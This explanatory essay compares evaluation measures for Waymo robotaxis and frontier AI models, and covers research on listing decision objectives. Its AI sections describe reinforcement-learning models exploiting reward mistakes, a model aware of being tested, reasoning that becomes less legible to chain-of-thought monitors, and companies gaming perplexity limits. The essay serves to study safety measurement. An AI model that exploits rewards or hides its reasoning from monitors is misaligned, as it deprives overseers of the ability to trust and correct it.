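Much of the San Francisco difference comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to what a human driver would face on the same trips, but the fivefold gap is a good reason to treat both percentages as rough.

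Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. A crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is persuasive, but it does not show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

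The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person. Insurance data give a slightly tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

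IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but wants better federal data. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so even the IIHS study relied on figures Waymo chose to publish. Its results do not cover Waymo's competitors or cities Waymo has not yet entered.

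### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025, after news reports of a violation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

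The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. The software sometimes classified a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. Keeping the bus moving, which is only a means to other ends, took priority over protecting the children.

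Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said its cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That was true, but it did not address the school district's complaint.

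CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district recorded five more violations in November and another on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

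On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall worked. The query replaces the October 2025 investigation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not published the total or decided whether the fix was inadequate.

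Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but citations are a poor proxy for violations. For example, the first passing that Waymo traced to the August software did not lead to a citation. A fair comparison with human drivers would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered, as well as how many it passed.

### Emergency crews and blocked streets

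San Francisco's complaints are mainly about emergency access. In July 2026, first responders said driverless cars were blocking emergency routes and delaying their response, and a city supervisor proposed fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A CNN investigation had found similar disruption the month before, along with close calls involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Maxwell's summary in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026).

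On 4 July dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not raise the injury rate. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, took the matter up with the state, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

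Such incidents were still happening in November, when a Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars on a freeway (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). Smaller nuisances, such as parking violations, are easier to count. By the city's count, Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about 15 a day (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The fines came to $957,008.

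Unlike parking offences, blocked emergency routes can lead to deaths. If a patient dies because an ambulance came late, Waymo's crash figures don't include that death, even though the reason for collecting them is to save lives. The crash rate is therefore a poor proxy for the total effect on life and health, whether or not anyone values emergency access for its own sake.

### Cruise's crash and its permit

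California had already removed one robotaxi company from its roads for reasons beyond its crash rate. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its system then failed by trying to pull over, dragging her along the road.

About three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had at first not shown them video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this account, but later admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left the dragging out.

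A regulator that looked only at crash rates would have counted one serious injury. The DMV also needed to trust what Cruise told it, and a low crash rate could not give it that trust. Cruise did not publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues would have needed to compare its crash rate with Waymo's or human drivers'.

### If saving lives is the only end

On Waymo's figures, suspending a safer service has victims too. Earlier in 2026, when its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The latest rates give much the same answer:

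4 × (0.21 − 0.01) = 0.8 serious-injury crashes prevented per week

A six-month suspension would therefore lead to about 21 more serious-injury crashes, assuming human drivers drove those miles instead. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the figure would still be about 10. The number of additional crashes would grow with the fleet, which Claims Journal reports may increase fivefold to 20,000 cars.

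Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. The people who would be hurt during a suspension of robotaxi service are hard to identify, but that is no reason to give them less weight than a child at a bus stop.

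Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could offset some of the benefit by adding traffic. But at Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would need to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

The Austin district asked for much less than a suspension, and we can roughly estimate the effect of granting its request. Waymo has driven about 21 million miles in Austin, nearly all since the start of 2025, or roughly 260,000 a week. If 15 percent of this driving is at school pick-up and drop-off times, that comes to 1.4 million miles over a 36-week school year. Based on Waymo's rates for Austin, handing those miles to human drivers would cause about four more injury crashes a year, with about a one in four chance that at least one would be serious.

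The 19 violations took place over roughly 15 weeks, a rate of about 45 per school year. If serious injuries are all that matters, suspending service at school times is worthwhile only if each illegal passing has more than about a 1 in 190 chance of causing one. The 25 passings recorded in Austin and Atlanta are too few to rule out a chance that high, but it is probably much lower, since there is usually no child in the car's path and the cars can still detect pedestrians. Someone who cares only about lives should probably let Waymo keep driving while it fixes the fault.

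Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Cruise and the other an Uber test car in 2018, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. If one child's death at a school bus could do the same to Waymo, its school-bus violations threaten many more lives than that child's, because Waymo's cars can save lives only if the public consents to their use.

### If rules and consent count separately

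Most people would say that cars should stop for school buses to keep children from being hurt. If that is the reason, scoring compliance separately from injuries counts the same benefit twice. The Austin district needs a further reason to count the violations for more than the risk they add.

Evaluators can reasonably treat obeying school bus laws as an end in itself. The benefits of safer driving are spread over everyone on the road, while the risk from an illegal passing falls on particular children whose parents never agreed to it. The law forbids drivers to impose that risk, however well they drive otherwise. Similarly, a surgeon who saves many lives still needs a patient's permission to operate. Emergency access can also be an end in itself if residents want firefighters to be in control at a fire, whether or not a delay injures anyone.

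By the Austin estimate, suspending robotaxi service at school times is worthwhile if preventing about 190 illegal passings matters more than preventing one serious-injury crash and about 15 lesser ones. Some parents would accept that trade, and others would not once they saw that the extra crashes could also injure children. Anyone who treats stopping for a school bus as an absolute requirement would not consider the trade.

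Waymo could avoid much of this conflict by making its cars wait until a school bus had clearly put away its stop arm, whatever a remote worker said. Cars behind might wait a little longer, and Waymo would still have to make an exception for a fire engine that needed to get past.

For people who count rule-keeping separately, the crash comparison omits an objective. But conditions had also changed in Austin, where the fault appeared only after the August 2025 software release. Waymo's published rates average across all its software versions, so a new fault can easily go unnoticed. The company uses a separate safety process to decide whether each version is ready, and that process did not stop the August release.

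### Which regulator decides what

Nobody in the American system makes the whole decision:

| Body | What it can do | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Investigate defects and require recalls | Whether a fault creates an unreasonable safety risk, even without a crash |
| NTSB | Investigate and recommend changes | The probable cause of particular incidents |
| California DMV | Grant or suspend permits to test and deploy driverless cars | Safety on public roads and the company's honesty about it |
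| California Public Utilities Commission | Grant permits to carry paying passengers | Passenger safety and service |
| San Francisco | Issue parking tickets and press the state to act | Parking, traffic and emergency access |
| Austin school district | Record violations and ask Waymo to stop | Whether cars stop for its buses |

The local authorities closest to the complaints have the least power to act on them. Austin's schools could only ask Waymo to stay away at certain hours, and Waymo was evidently still driving then, because the incident the NTSB examined happened at 7:55 on a school morning. San Francisco's mayor had to raise the July traffic jam with the state.

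NHTSA has more power but is asking a narrower question. Its recall query will examine whether the software fix worked and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA cannot determine either from Waymo's low injury rate, and a finding that the fix failed would not mean that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

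## Capability limits for frontier models as a stand-in for risk

Waymo can calculate a crash rate because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no such record for the worst harms people fear from them. Nobody knows how many extra epidemics a chatbot that understands virology would cause, and nobody wants to wait for epidemics to find out. Developers therefore test what a model can do and use its capabilities to judge what harm might follow. The largest companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set rules for using these test results in decisions about release.

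### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a fairly typical example, tracks three kinds of severe harm in its April 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon of either kind. An internal committee reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

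A company can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must show that it has good enough safeguards, such as filters that block questions about growing pathogens, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The choice of categories matters because a model that is dangerous in a way they don't cover never triggers this requirement. The company can also hold a model back for reasons unrelated to these thresholds, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests.

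Evaluators have to measure "meaningful help" indirectly, using exam-style questions about virology, problems in laboratory technique, and sometimes trials in which volunteers attempt part of the work with and without a model. They use the scores as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Anthropic has described how capability tests can stop being a useful stand-in for risk. When it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high, either. The new version relies more on regular risk reports, in which the company argues its case about the overall risk. It also separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt regardless of what its competitors do from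 those it thinks the whole industry needs.

### Which harms have thresholds

| Framework | Harms with capability thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
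| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; and, more tentatively, models that could undermine human control |

All three lists include biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic's has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind's has one for manipulation. None covers biased risk scores, flattery or bad medical advice. The companies deal with some of these elsewhere, and they could fairly reply that rules for preventing catastrophes need not cover other harms.

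OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The April 2025 revision removed the category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

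The revision also required a tracked harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Political persuasion fits these conditions badly, since it usually works slowly and its effects mix with those of everything else people hear.

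Testable thresholds are a reasonable goal, but requiring a harm to be measurable lets a company leave out a serious harm that is poorly measured, when poor measurement might be a reason to worry more. The replacement is also weaker because investigators can find an influence operation only after the model is in use, whereas a tracked category could have blocked the release. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing the update that made its model flatter users. The old category would probably not have stopped that update, because it covered changing people's beliefs, and flattery mostly leaves beliefs unchanged.

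Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added its threshold for harmful manipulation. Two companies with similar products and expertise therefore disagree about whether to count manipulation among the harms that can trigger safeguards, and the same test result could have different consequences at each.

### How much risk is too much?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that frameworks based on capability limits limit the wrong quantity. Capabilities matter because of the harm they might lead to. A more direct rule would limit the harm itself, for example by requiring that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

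Capability limits and risk limits can lead to different verdicts. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Model A raises each group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and anyone can download it. Model B raises the chance by 10 points, but its safeguards stop 19 of the 20 groups from getting any help.

Model A: 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 extra successful attacks a year

Model B: 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 extra successful attacks a year

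Under a capability threshold of 5 points, model B's developer would have to prove that its safeguards work, while model A's developer would face no requirements, although model A is four times as dangerous.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. There are no good records of how many groups try to make such weapons, and a company with a launch date may find it easy to believe a low figure. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and, at least for now, base decisions mainly on those thresholds rather than on risk estimates. If the estimates become more reliable, they recommend that companies use them more directly.

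A capability threshold can be worked out backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the limit is 0.1 extra attacks a year from an unprotected model, and 20 groups are trying, the threshold should be a 0.5 percentage point increase in each group's yearly chance of success. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the right threshold could be anywhere from 2 points down to about 0.13. This method doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but the company has to face it before it has a finished model that it would like to sell. Other people can also see and dispute the assumption about 20 groups, whereas nobody can identify the similar assumption in a threshold picked because it sounded alarming.

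Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, still leaves that decision to companies. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They must also define measurable tiers of risk and explain how these determine whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities, and companies may add risk estimates or a model's behavioral tendencies. The code thus asks for evidence about both capabilities and risk, much as Koessler and colleagues do.

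The code is firmer about which harms to consider, requiring every company that signs the chapter to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

### A measure that needs no list of harms

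All these rules depend on somebody thinking of a harm in advance. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In later training, which includes reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unseen text after pretraining.

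Suppose a model reads four tokens, and the probabilities that it gave to the ones that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The product here is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing evenly among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

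Pachocki uses perplexity mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2. He does not know what the capabilities will be and accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

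He proposes that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

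Perplexity has two advantages over a list of named harms. A fall in perplexity can show that a model is much more capable in general, even if nobody has written a test for the particular ability that makes it dangerous. Perplexity can also be measured before the later training begins, when stopping is cheaper. But it doesn't show the company which new abilities to guard against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

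Perplexity also compares well with the single number that legislators already use, the amount of computation in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Training methods have improved so quickly that a company can build a stronger model with the same computation, an improvement that would show up in perplexity but not in a count of operations.

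### Seven times faster, on one company's code

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the results OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

How urgent a limit of 0.70 would be depends on whether the recent rate of improvement lasts. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but would need nearly a year and a half at the old one.

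The data are limited to one fixed set of text, taken from OpenAI's own codebase and kept out of training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz himself doubts but thinks possible. 机器之心 reports that METR put the acceleration in loss at roughly four to ten times, but found no acceleration of that size in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Either the index fails to capture some of the improvement, or a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability.

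### Two limits with opposite verdicts

A model that predicts text better is not always better at tasks. Suppose that, of the two invented models above, developers give the one with a perplexity of 4 long training that rewards it for writing correct programs, and it then solves eight problems in ten. The one with a perplexity of 2 gets no such training and solves five. Their recorded perplexities are still 4 and 2, because researchers measured them before the later training began.

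This has happened with real models. In Anthropic's reply to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His first objection rests mainly on OpenAI's own figures. The table, from 机器之心's account, shows those figures beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

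| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator that forbade any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the other three models. If it had instead forbidden any model with a capability score above 140, it would have stopped o1 and o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. The choice of measure reverses the verdict for three of the four models.

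The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits with much of o3's gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with capability scores rising from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed at 0.279. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason for caution, although a model with a higher loss may need just as much.

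Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4 on this measure, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably little else that OpenAI released before 2026. The comparison may make perplexity look like a somewhat worse measure than it is, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that.

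These examples count against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki asked for "other measurements" as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that he listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI system that does AI research better than people can. If so, a limit on perplexity would not prevent the development that most worries both companies.

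### Comparing companies, and cheating

Companies would need a common scale before they could share a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well.

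This problem seems fixable. An evaluator could measure loss per character instead of per token, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for every company to use. Until then, losses can't be compared across companies. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but each company used its own data and units.

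Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies normally want high scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but others are subtler. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how training winds down, adding other training goals, and testing on text in a format that the model has not learned. These changes would not necessarily make the finished product worse.

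Kaplan argues that a capability score is harder to manipulate downwards, because customers notice a worse product and auditors can catch a false report. Kaplan is right about the product, but a company could sell a good product and test it half-heartedly. The scores in Anthropic's comparison depend partly on the testers' choices, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A limit on capability would need an outside tester with a strong incentive to bring out the model's full capability.

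Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is easier to check than a company's written argument that its model is safe, and they still favour the proposal. They expect that auditors would catch the worst cheating and that the companies could then improve the rule.

### Would a limit make training less safe?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a model may learn to exploit a mistake in how any of them assigns rewards. More intensive training can strengthen that habit.

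Anthropic supports this with an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four models that went through later training together. The models built on stronger pretraining behaved better. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this comparison preliminary, and it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. The models differ in the strength of their pretraining, and the comparison does not show what happens when developers do more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which is what the limit is supposed to encourage. The argument about the effect of that extra reinforcement learning rests on Anthropic's experience with faulty environments.

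OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects that better pretraining will improve the monitoring models too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. A limit on pretraining might preserve readable reasoning but still encourage models to exploit their rewards, so it could either improve or reduce safety.

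Larsen and colleagues worry that companies under a capability limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, a company broke it, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. The researchers would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still think a temporary delay is worthwhile because it gives people more time to prepare.

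### Limits and the ability to monitor

The two companies disagree much more about measures than about goals. Both want to avoid AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly for science and medicine. Any limit has to balance control against those benefits, and perplexity measures neither. Even if every company reported perplexity honestly, it could be a poor proxy for control.

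A capability figure also leaves out how well a company can monitor its agents. The same model is more dangerous at a company that cannot tell what its agents are doing. Pachocki made a similar point in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He concluded that confidence in monitoring would increasingly set the pace of progress. His November proposal keeps this idea, since it would require a company to improve its monitoring before passing the limit.

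Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the loss of control that both companies fear. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Lorica, too, thinks that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

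These measures are harder to compare than perplexity. Two companies might both say that AI does half their research when one is counting lines of code and the other decisions about which experiments to run. Kaplan would address this by having independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators could test unreleased models, which matters because a company can use a model to speed up its own research months before the public sees it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested that companies keep each new frontier model out of AI research for a set number of days after training, to leave time for evaluating it. This rule wouldn't require agreement on how capable the model is, but someone would still have to decide what to test and which results would justify waiting longer.

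## Ways of settling the objectives before the test

The simplest way to decide what an evaluation should measure is to ask the people concerned what they want, but most people are surprisingly bad at saying what they want, even from their own decisions.

### Half a list

In 2008 Bond and colleagues reported three experiments with business students. In the first, students imagined choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. They wrote down every objective they considered relevant. They then read a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those they had already written down.

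The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed an average of 6.0 relevant objectives on their own and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the master list. Before seeing it, 71 percent had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 percent had missed the most important one. The 71 percent makes the omissions seem slightly worse than they were, because the average student had thought of 3.6 of the five.

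Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this. Students who wrote short lists did not miss more than students who wrote long ones. In the third experiment, students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and could ask others for ideas, but still missed more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

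Experienced managers had the same trouble. In the mid-1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what Seagate Software should try to achieve. Its parent company had just assembled it from about a dozen smaller firms. Keeney spent about an hour with each executive and let them extend their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 36 percent of these objectives. Although Keeney's questions covered both customers and society, only six executives had named any objective about customers, and only one had named any about society.

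A team planning an AI evaluation is in much the same position as these executives. Its members usually work for one organisation and have to consider what outsiders want as well as what they want themselves.

Bond and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions. A forgotten objective changes a choice only if the options differ on it, so a student who forgets location loses nothing if every school they are considering is in the same city. Bond and colleagues do cite research by Paul Nutt, who found that organisations made better decisions when they considered a wider set of criteria.

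### Asking a second time

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for prompts that would help people list more of their objectives. They had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, and the average student listed 6.4. They then randomly gave each student one of six follow-up requests, five of which began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

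| Follow-up request | Average number of objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| No warning: review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

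The first row roughly corresponds to ending a planning meeting by asking whether the team has forgotten anything. Telling people that they almost certainly have forgotten something works about five times as well and takes no extra effort. The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the warning had also told them that missed objectives are usually just as important.

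Showing people examples of objectives can make them overlook more of their own. In another experiment, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing a business school, and some of them first saw four examples: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of core marketing. These students later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. All four examples concerned quality or reputation, so a more varied set might have done less harm. A hospital that opens its planning meeting with the supplier's benchmark results is probably making the same mistake.

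This result supports the common objection that master lists steer people's answers. The list may have suggested some of the objectives that students "recognised". When Bond and colleagues asked students to rate the importance of objectives in the 2008 internship study, they included an irrelevant one, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not simply rating everything highly. But it had never been on the master list, so we can't tell from its low score whether students would have ticked it there.

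The researchers recommend that people first write their own lists, then try to double them, and only then consult a master list or discuss the matter as a group. The master list can still influence them, but by then they have recorded their own ideas.

It also seems to help to think about values before seeing the options, as Keeney recommends. In *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, Leon (1999) had one group develop objectives for a decision by starting from values and another by starting from the available options. According to Bond and colleagues, starting from values gave a more inclusive picture of the decision.

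### Keeney's method and AI

Very little published work seems to apply Keeney's method directly to evaluating AI systems. The nearest recent research uses AI to write objectives for other decisions. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had AI models generate objectives for organisations and public policy. Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were badly flawed because they left out important objectives, included unnecessary ones and repeated others. Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning* adds that the sets often contained means objectives where fundamental ones belonged. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the result may be out of date.

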